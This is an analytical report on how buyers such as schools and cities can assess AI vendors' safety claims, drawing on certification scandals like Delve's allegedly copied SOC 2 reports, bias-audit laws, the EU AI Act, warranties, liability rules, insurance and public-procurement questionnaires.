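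TRUSTe's seal also became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, judged by their later behaviour. The share was 1.8% two years later and 3.4% by January 2006. Edelman argues that reputable companies founded the scheme to avoid regulation and gave the seal a good name, and that less reputable ones then joined while visitors were slow to notice. If he is right, buyers in 2030 shouldn't trust AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 just because the first companies to obtain them were good ones, since those companies might have passed any test.

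### Delve and the identical reports

A buyer of AI is much more likely to meet a SOC 2 report than a privacy seal, and in 2026 SOC 2 had a scandal of its own. Two students founded the startup Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve sold software that it said used AI to get companies through SOC 2 audits in days instead of the usual months. Its customers included several AI companies. Outside auditors were supposed to test the evidence that Delve's customers collected.

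In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous former customer, accused Delve of faking the process. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyses files that the company had accidentally left open to the public, including 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents" during the period, with the same missing word. All 259 also reported no significant changes to key staff. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had described its business. DeepDelver also alleges that the software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

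DeepDelver has a grievance against Delve and admits that the writer's own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate. Shared wording in the description of a company's controls might also be innocent, because many companies use similar controls. An innocent reason for 259 identical test results is much harder to find, because the auditor is supposed to write them after looking at each company's evidence.

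Delve denies the allegations. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them, and that its materials are standard templates. Delve's chief executive had earlier told customers by email that the leaked reports were drafts and that the customers' audits were valid. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

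The accountants responded without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an accounting firm's work is "nonconforming", meaning it fails professional standards, if its reports, risk assessments and tests are identical because the firm hasn't tailored them to each client. Accounting firms inspect one another's work through peer review. The AICPA told reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they should compare several, often about five, when they see warning signs. Starting in June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early in the review process if the firm under review does SOC 2 work.

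Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had already reported in February that accountants worried software vendors' marketing was pressuring auditors to work quickly. The magazine's *SOC engagements* (2026) later advised auditors to look closely at their contracts with these vendors when they also audit the vendors' customers.

However, firms in the program undergo peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a blog post by a vendor, points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before anyone reviews its work. The post also quotes an AICPA notice promising action against members if the auditors involved turn out to have broken professional standards, but the AICPA cannot take such action against firms outside its membership.

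No court seems to have ruled on the allegations. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance news site, describes a class action in Texas whose amended complaint, filed on 5 April, names Delve alongside Mercor, an AI recruiting company. Mercor lost a large amount of personal data in March, after attackers planted malicious code that remained in LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, for about 40 minutes. Delve was not Mercor's supplier, but LiteLLM's makers had obtained their SOC 2 report through Delve. The plaintiffs allege that at least 494 reports were fabricated. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, reports that a class action filed in California on 21 April also names Delve. That may be the suit over the Mercor breach that the law firm Hausfeld says it filed in the same court that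 day (*Mercor Data Breach*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, the harm could spread well beyond Delve's customers, because buyers often check that a vendor has a SOC 2 report but not who wrote it. Suppose half of vendors are safe, strict auditors pass 95% of safe vendors and 10% of unsafe ones, and another firm passes everyone. If a third of the unsafe vendors that fail the strict audit go to the other firm, 40% of unsafe vendors get a report, and a buyer's confidence that a vendor with a report is safe falls from about 90% to 70%. If all of them go there, a report no longer helps buyers tell safe vendors from unsafe ones.

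A buyer doesn't need much expertise to do better than that. DeepDelver writes that many large customers never opened the report, but others asked for the risk assessment and simulated attack results that the company had mentioned in its answers. The company couldn't produce a real version of either and lost deals. A school district with twenty suppliers can also use the AICPA's method and compare their reports. DeepDelver found that copied reports look different at a glance because logos and company names shift the text onto different pages, but searching each report for the same few sentences reveals the copying. IANS suggests asking whether the auditor has any business relationship with the software vendor and how many clients it audits a year.

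### New York City's bias audits

Vendors can decline a voluntary certificate, so New York City made one kind of check compulsory. Since July 2023, employers there can use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning, but the city sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. A vendor's claim that its tool treats equally qualified men and women alike could be true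 with a ratio of 0.7 and false with a ratio of 1.

Few employers seem to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no tool to audit.

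Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with bad results may have decided the law didn't apply to them and published nothing. A job applicant who sees a good audit therefore learns little about the typical tool, though the law was meant to prevent this kind of selective publication.

The city did not look hard for violations. An audit of its enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The responsible city agency had reviewed the same companies and found one case. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about these tools in two years. This was a poor approach because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

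### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that marks students' work or screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers.

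For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including education and hiring, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body must help assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products such as medical devices where existing law already requires an outside assessment. A parent who sees the CE mark on a grading tool may assume that someone independent has tested it, but the mark means that the vendor has signed a statement about its own product.

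The signature is still better evidence than a claim in a brochure, because the vendor has to keep a technical file that the authorities can demand, and it can be fined heavily for a false declaration. The number of unsafe vendors that would sign anyway depends on how often the authorities check, and New York's experience is discouraging.

Buyers will have to wait for these declarations in any case. An amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the detailed technical standards weren't ready. A school that buys a marking tool this winter can't expect a declaration to come with it.

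### After the model is updated

AI vendors keep changing their products after the sale. Suppose that after the strict certifier examines a chatbot, a buyer is 90% confident that it is safe. The vendor then updates it every month, and each update has a 3% chance of making a safe system unsafe. Just before the next yearly test, after 11 updates, the buyer should be about 65% confident. With a test every quarter, confidence would not fall below about 85%.

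The 3% is invented, and the true figure may be much lower for small changes and much higher when a vendor replaces the underlying model. A homework app's vendor may not control such changes, because the model's supplier can make them too.

Certificates of procedure go out of date more slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company decides whether an update is safe to release, and that process can stay the same through many updates. This is a good reason to want such a certificate as well as tests of the product. A SOC 2 Type II report also covers procedures, but only for a period that has already ended.

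Under the EU's rules, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning after the sale don't count if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This spares vendors a new assessment for each small improvement, but in most cases the vendor decides whether a change is substantial. A buyer who sees the CE mark can't tell how much the product has changed since the assessment.

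### Repairs that defenders propose

AIUC handles updates by testing more often. A certificate could also name the exact version of the product and model that the certifier tested, and lapse when either changes, as Brundage and colleagues want for audit findings. Any buyer could then check whether the certificate still applies by comparing version numbers, provided that the vendor discloses them. But a vendor might delay a security fix to keep its certificate, so certifiers would need a quick way to approve small repairs.

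The AICPA is also taking comments until mid-January on proposed improvements to SOC 2's criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Better criteria would help with gaps in what auditors check, but wouldn't stop an auditor from signing a report without doing the checks.

Edelman has two suggestions that deal with the certifier instead. The first is to publish complaints about certified companies, or have a regulator collect them, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. This would help a non-expert more than most technical improvements, because anyone can see that something is wrong when a certifier receives thousands of complaints and never acts on one. Like reputation, complaints work best for harms that customers notice.

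The second is to let people sue a certifier that carelessly passes a bad company. At the time of Edelman's study, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman doubted that certifiers would offer a guarantee unless the law made them, since they would have to check more carefully and pay for their mistakes. But buyers can still read a certifier's terms and conditions, and a refusal to pay when it is wrong is a reason to trust it less.

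## The view that liability and warranties make checking less necessary

Edelman judged certifiers by whether they would pay when they were wrong, and a buyer can judge vendors the same way. A warranty is a contractual promise that a product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not. A school with a good warranty would have little need to know how the vendor tested its homework app. A vendor that has to pay for failures has reason to find out how often they happen and to prevent them.

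Liability can also solve problems that better information cannot. In the earlier example, a well-informed council would still choose the unsafe benefits system, because the people it wrongly flagged bore 50 of the harm. If the council or the vendor had to compensate them, the council would count that 50 and choose the safe system. When nobody knows how risky a product is, a vendor that must pay for any harm has a reason to run the missing tests. Liability also kept the market working in the earlier experiment with AI buyers and sellers.

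### How a warranty can separate safe vendors from unsafe ones

Suppose a safe system fails 1% of its customers, an unsafe one fails 10%, and a warranty pays the customer 200 after a failure. The warranty costs the safe vendor an average of 2 per sale and the unsafe vendor 20. If customers will pay 15 more for a system with a warranty, the safe vendor gains 13 by offering one and the unsafe vendor loses 5. Only the safe vendor offers it, so customers can tell which system is safe without knowing either failure rate.

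The warranty also gives vendors a financial reason to reduce failures. A vendor that offers it and cuts its failure rate from 10% to 1% saves 18 per sale, so safety work that achieves this reduction for less than 18 per sale is profitable.

This depends on customers collecting the payout. Suppose they can prove a failure and trace it to the vendor in only one case in five. The expected costs fall to 0.4 and 4, both vendors offer the warranty, and customers can no longer use it to tell the vendors apart. Customers who realised this would stop paying extra for it. In this example, a payout of 200 separates the vendors only if customers can prove more than three quarters of failures.

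A larger payout can make up for failures that buyers can't prove. If only one failure in five is provable, any payout between 750 and 7,500 would again make the warranty worth offering for the safe vendor but not for the unsafe one. But most software contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees it has received. Delay also makes a warranty a weaker signal of safety. If vendors value money 10% less for each year they can put off paying it, a three-year court case cuts the unsafe vendor's cost from 20 to about 14.6, which is just low enough to make the warranty worth offering.

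| Terms and circumstances | Cost to safe vendor | Cost to unsafe vendor | Who offers the warranty for an extra 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 200 after every failure | 2 | 20 | Safe vendor only |
| Pays 200, but customers can prove one failure in five | 0.4 | 4 | Both |
| Capped at the system's price of 100 | 1 | 10 | Both |
| Pays 200 three years late | 1.5 | 14.6 | Both |
| Pays 1,000, and customers can prove one failure in five | 2 | 20 | Safe vendor only |

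### What AI contracts promise

Vendors back some claims with money. Adobe, Microsoft and Google all offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs and damages, against claims that AI output infringes copyright. *Dream machine* (2026) calls this the clearest single signal that a company got the consent it needed for its training data. A company may also offer an indemnity because it is rich enough to lose a few cases, or expects to win them. The paper itself cites an April 2024 Bloomberg report about AI-generated images in the stock library that Adobe used for training.

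Promises about safety and accuracy have usually been much weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is", with any faults included, and disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy. They typically capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the amount the customer had paid. The institute was campaigning for the EU to regulate these developers directly, but the terms were public, so anyone could check its reading of them.

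*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of AI coding tools, found that Anthropic caps its total liability at the amount the customer has paid or $100, whichever is greater. A customer that had paid $240 and lost $10,000 could recover at most $240. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them against certain claims, so a customer could have to pay for the vendor's defence.

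OpenAI indemnifies business customers over its models' output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. That exclusion is easier to defend than a low cap on liability, because a customer with complete protection might stop taking precautions. But it also gives the vendor grounds to dispute a claim, and a school may have no record of which filters were on at the time.

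Large customers can often negotiate better terms. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that customers can choose more expensive enterprise versions with higher liability caps. Even a small buyer can learn something by asking what a higher cap would cost. In the example above, doubling the payout from 200 to 400 costs the safe vendor 2 and the unsafe vendor 20, so a vendor that raises the cap for a low price shows some confidence in its product, though it may also be confident that nobody will be able to prove a failure.

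The broadest comparison of AI contracts with other software contracts comes from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Olga Mack of Stanford's CodeX centre published TermScout's figures, which compare a sample of AI vendors with the wider market for software sold as an online service.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
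|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so small differences in the table may mean little, but the gap in warranties is large enough to take seriously. Liability caps are so common that a buyer can't learn much from finding one. Only 17% of AI vendors offer warranties, so a warranty would be a useful signal if those vendors are the safer ones, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

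A warranty can cover the error rate that a vendor advertises. Vendors argue that AI is probabilistic, which makes a rigid warranty hard to honour, but an advertised error rate is already a statement about probability. Suppose a hospital scores 100 randomly chosen notes each quarter, and the vendor owes 200 if five or more contain a harmful error. A tool that makes harmful errors in 1% of notes would trigger the payment about 0.3% of the time, while one with a 10% rate would trigger it about 98% of the time. The vendor's expected quarterly payments would be about 0.7 and 195, respectively. The hospital doesn't have to prove that any error injured a patient, and the scoring takes its doctors about eight hours.

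Liability and warranties reduce the need for checking only when failures are common and easy to recognise, and a hospital could also find those failures in a pilot. The vendor Pieces guaranteed its severe hallucination rate by contract, but a hospital would have had to score thousands of summaries to claim on it. A warranty on a rate mostly moves the buyer's checking to after the sale. That still helps, because the vendor knows the checks will continue through every update.

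Vendors seem more willing to disclose information than to accept liability. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract software company, lists clauses on transparency, audit rights and incident reporting as becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations as still contested.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Injured people can sometimes claim compensation from a vendor even if its contract excludes liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how the manufacturer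 presented the product, so a vendor that advertises its chatbot as safe for children will probably face a higher standard. A contract cannot limit the vendor's liability to the injured person.

Several of the rules make failures easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the vendor does disclose the evidence but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the harm, and the court must then presume it. The vendor can rebut these presumptions. In the worked example, rules like these would raise the share of provable failures above one in five.

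The vendor also stays liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for harm caused by its failure to supply a necessary safety update, as long as the software remains under its control. It has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may matter most for frontier models, whose makers can plausibly say that nobody knew how to find the problem.

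If a homework app's advice injures a pupil, the pupil can claim compensation from the vendor, which counts as the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The pupil may also be able to claim from the company that built the underlying model, if a defect in the model made the app defective. The vendor owes the pupil the same amount even if the school was also careless.

But the school can't use the directive to recover its own losses, such as the cost of replacing the app. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A benefit claimant who wrongly goes without money for a month can't claim unless an injury follows. The same is true of a job applicant rejected by a biased tool, and of a pupil whose messages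 leak, since a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data. These people may have claims under discrimination or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a commercial example of the same gap. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses its AI agent causes, and the directive doesn't help them because it covers harm to people, not lost money.

Member states must also write the directive into national law. On 4 December, five days before the rules were due to apply, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

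A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have gone further by letting courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused the harm, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 and, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, formally withdrew it in October 2025. One of the Parliament's committees had called it premature and unnecessary.

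The argument resumed this autumn, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets requirements that the authorities enforce, and does little to compensate a school or patient after something goes wrong. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, also discussed with Jahangir (2026) the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a system.

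### American lawsuits over safety claims

American authorities have mostly used consumer protection law, which bans deceptive marketing. Under this law, a regulator can act against a deceptive safety claim without proving that it led to a particular injury.

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive AI marketing. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) lists several of its cases. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000, and accessiBe paid $1 million for misstating whether its product met disability law. The FTC also acted against Evolv over its AI weapons detection and against IntelliVision, which said its facial recognition was unbiased but lacked the evidence. The IntelliVision case is the most useful precedent for buyers because it is much easier to show that a company has no evidence for a claim of fairness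 than to show that its software is unfair.

The penalties were modest, and the list comes from a company that sells AI guarantees and so benefits when buyers worry. Still, a vendor that knows the FTC may ask for its evidence has some reason to gather that evidence before making a claim.

State governments are now suing OpenAI, a much larger company. Florida filed the first suit in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

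On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The states say OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

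No court has ruled on these allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but one of the attorneys general suing are Republicans. Only eight states joined, compared with 42 that sued Meta in 2023. But settlements can be large enough to affect even the biggest companies. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram.

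If these cases reach trial, they could also produce information that no buyer could get, because lawyers can demand internal emails and question staff under oath. Florida's claim about suppressed warnings concerns the company's own conduct, so testing the product can't settle it.

Liability for false claims may lead vendors to say less, because regulators can test a precise error rate but have very little to test in a phrase like "built with safety in mind." Liability makes the remaining claims more believable, but it may leave buyers with fewer of them. The Texas settlement with Pieces partly avoids this problem, since the company can still advertise metrics that it explains.

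### Mobley v. Workday

The most developed American case about a vendor's responsibility is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit over hiring software, which he brought against the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening tools and that every employer turned him down. The claims now cover discrimination by race, age, sex and disability.

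Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that this theory doesn't make a spreadsheet's maker responsible when an employer uses the spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40. Workday was different because, the applicants alleged, its own software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Workday can therefore face claims over what its AI does, but employers remain responsible for screening on criteria that they chose.

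In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss most of the case and ruled that California's discrimination law could apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Workday says the claims are false and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

The applicants have had trouble checking that. Strydom reports that the court treated Workday's bias tests of one screening tool as confidential legal work, so the applicants can't see them. They also can't get the application records from Workday, because those belong to the employers. So a vendor can tell customers it tests for bias while withholding the tests from people suing it over bias.

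The case is also slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The next major hearing, on whether the applicants can sue as a full class, is on 9 March 2027. Under the earlier assumptions, a three-year delay was enough to make a warranty useless as a signal. Workday has surely spent a lot on lawyers, so even an undecided case puts some pressure on a vendor. But if courts can't tell safe vendors from unsafe ones early, that pressure falls on both. Few people bring such cases, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI.

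### Do insurers check what buyers cannot?

An insurer that pays when a system fails wants to know how often that will happen, and it can afford specialists. It also sees insurance claims from many customers, so it could notice a pattern of incidents that no single school would. If insurers charged unsafe vendors more, a school could learn a lot about a vendor's safety just by asking what premium the vendor pays.

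For now, many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and others had filed by April to use these clauses or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by the middle of the year. It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. In July, Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that insurers were still weighing their options. She expected some to charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

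Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, said that without them insurers might refuse some customers altogether. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

The exclusions suggest that insurers find AI hard to price, but they don't help a buyer choose between vendors, because a blanket clause treats careful and careless vendors alike. They can also leave the buyer without cover. If a chatbot's advice injures a pupil and the family sues the school, the school's own insurer may refuse to pay.

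Insurers are also non-expert buyers in a sense, since a vendor usually knows more about its product than they do. In the worked example, the expected payout was 2 for a safe vendor and 20 for an unsafe one. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart, and expected equal numbers of each, would have to charge 11 to break even. Many safe vendors would rather cover their own expected losses of 2, and as they dropped out the premium would rise towards 20. Akerlof's 1970 paper used medical insurance for older people to illustrate the same problem.

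Insurers can avoid this if they test before they sell. Armilla evaluates an AI system and, if the system passes, issues a performance guarantee backed by insurers including Swiss Re. In its example, a vendor guarantees 92% accuracy on a defined dataset. This has an advantage over a certificate because an insurer has to pay claims if its testing is too lenient, whereas a certifier still collects its fee. Armilla also cites an IDC forecast that 90% of AI vendors will rely on such guarantees by 2028. That looks very optimistic, since only 17% of the AI contracts in TermScout's sample even warranted that the product matched its documentation.

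A school would need to read what the guarantee covers. An insurer that promises 92% accuracy on one dataset owes nothing if the app leaks messages or does worse on the school's own pupils. Good average performance also doesn't rule out rare disasters. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulated companies that could buy insurance when they adopted AI, and the vendor with the lowest average error had a relatively high risk of extreme losses. The vendors were invented, so the simulation shows only that low average error and a high risk of extreme losses can occur together. An insurer that pays for extreme losses has a reason to measure that risk, while a buyer that compares accuracy scores would miss it.

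### Who is left with the loss

Some harms would cost more than the vendor could pay. Suppose a small company with assets of $5 million sells a system that could cause $500 million of damage. The chance of that damage is 1% a year if the company skips its safety work and 0.1% if it doesn't. The safety work prevents $4.5 million of expected harm a year, but it reduces the company's own expected losses by only $45,000, because the company can't lose more than it owns. The company might therefore skip the work even if the law made it liable for all the damage.

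Governments could require vendors to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they cause, as many require drivers to. But if insurers won't cover AI, this rule would shut out safe vendors along with unsafe ones. Making model developers share the liability helps when a small vendor has built its product on a large company's model, and the EU directive does this for some injuries. Even the largest companies could not pay for the worst disasters people fear from frontier models, so nobody can rely on damages alone to prevent them.

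Smaller losses often fall on the buyer. The law firm Honigman asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth if the vendor has no insurance behind it. A school can ask the vendor for proof that its insurance explicitly covers AI, and can ask its own insurer for a document showing whether its policy has one of the new exclusions. An administrator can read both documents.

The buyer may also have to answer to regulators. The FTC has warned companies that if an AI system fails or produces biased results, "you can't just blame a third-party developer of the technology". It banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after finding that its use of the technology had harmed customers. If a school or hospital can lose its right to use a technology, a refund from the vendor won't make up for failing to check.

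## Do vendors give usable answers when governments ask? Evidence from public procurement

Cities spend more than schools and vendors want their business, so people who trust buyers' own checks expect a city to get the facts about an AI system by asking. People who think AI is a market for lemons expect it to get marketing, since a vendor with a weak product can fill in a questionnaire as confidently as one with a strong product. American local governments have been questioning vendors in a standard way since 2023, and researchers have now studied the answers.

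### The GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition is a group of American state and local governments with more than 600 public-sector members. Its vendor questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions about training data, test results, intended use and similar topics. The coalition keeps a searchable public register of completed sheets. In practice, a vendor has to submit a completed sheet before it can join the coalition or sell to its members.

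*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed sheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, 10 the middle and 7 the top. One vendor said it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another said it had used "tens of thousands of images". On governance, some vendors left the answer blank or gave a broken link.

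Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some vendors answered the performance question with a benefit to the customer, such as a 70–90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. A city would also want to know how many of the faster reports contain mistakes.

Even the numbers vendors gave were hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Its chatbot might get about one in ten of residents' questions wrong, or far more or fewer, depending on what the vendor tested it on. None of the 39 vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

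These answers look much more like what the lemons view predicts. But Kuehnert and colleagues scored the sheets and didn't test the products, so a vendor with a vague sheet may still have a safe system. These vendors had joined a scheme that promotes openness, so the typical vendor probably discloses less, though a vendor may tell a serious customer more in private than it will put in a public register.

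### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they expect anything they write to a government to become public. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning anyone, including a competitor, can request it under freedom of information laws. Another called its methods "our edge". Small companies without lawyers were especially cautious. Other vendors couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what that company had trained it on.

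Trade secrecy explains the missing training data better than the missing test results. A competitor might learn something from a list of datasets, but very little from knowing that a chatbot gives a wrong answer 4% of the time. Vendors that named a measure but left out the number may never have measured it on work like the city's, or may have disliked the result.

Vendors also lose little by being vague. The coalition mainly checks whether a vendor has completed the sheet and leaves each government to judge the answers. Some officials don't want the technical detail. One told the researchers that what mattered was "how does it solve the problem?" A city that assumed the worst about vendors that stay silent, as buyers in theory should, would reject more than half of these vendors, probably including some good ones.

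Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through a "mandatory human review process". An official who reads that can ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see and how often they overrule the system. One official said that a vendor had answered more openly because it didn't fear a "gotcha". The researchers volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which may have led them to judge its form more favorably, but they also advise it not to certify vendors based on the sheets alone. They want governments to combine the sheets with audits and trials.

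Talking with a vendor helps only if the city has someone who can follow the answers. Many agencies instead rely on SOC 2 reports, which don't evaluate the AI.

### How American cities buy AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities about what happens before and after a vendor answers a city's questions. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves.

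In the full process, a city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the replies, the best few vendors give demonstrations, and the city signs a contract with one of them. The cities generally had to sign before they could use a system behind a paywall, so they saw it work on their own cases only afterward. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. One city found that its contract allowed it only five support calls.

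Most AI never goes through this process. Employees can buy anything below a certain price with a city payment card, use a free tool, accept a donation or "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. Price limits are sensible for purchases such as school buses, but they are a poor guide to the risks of AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.

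Vendors also add AI features to software that cities already use under contracts signed years ago. Employees in several cities struggled to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

When officials did review a purchase, many didn't know what to ask, and vendors rarely volunteered basic facts. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. Vendors often refused to answer questions, sometimes even about whether they would train their models on the city's data or how accurate the system was for different groups of people. Officials who did get figures might not know how to judge them. A privacy manager whose city requested performance figures asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

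But asking sometimes worked. One vendor admitted that its autonomous drones were inaccurate in some environments, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places. In another city, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy did not accept that answer and required a review of every AI purchase, so she turned the product down. Elsewhere, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

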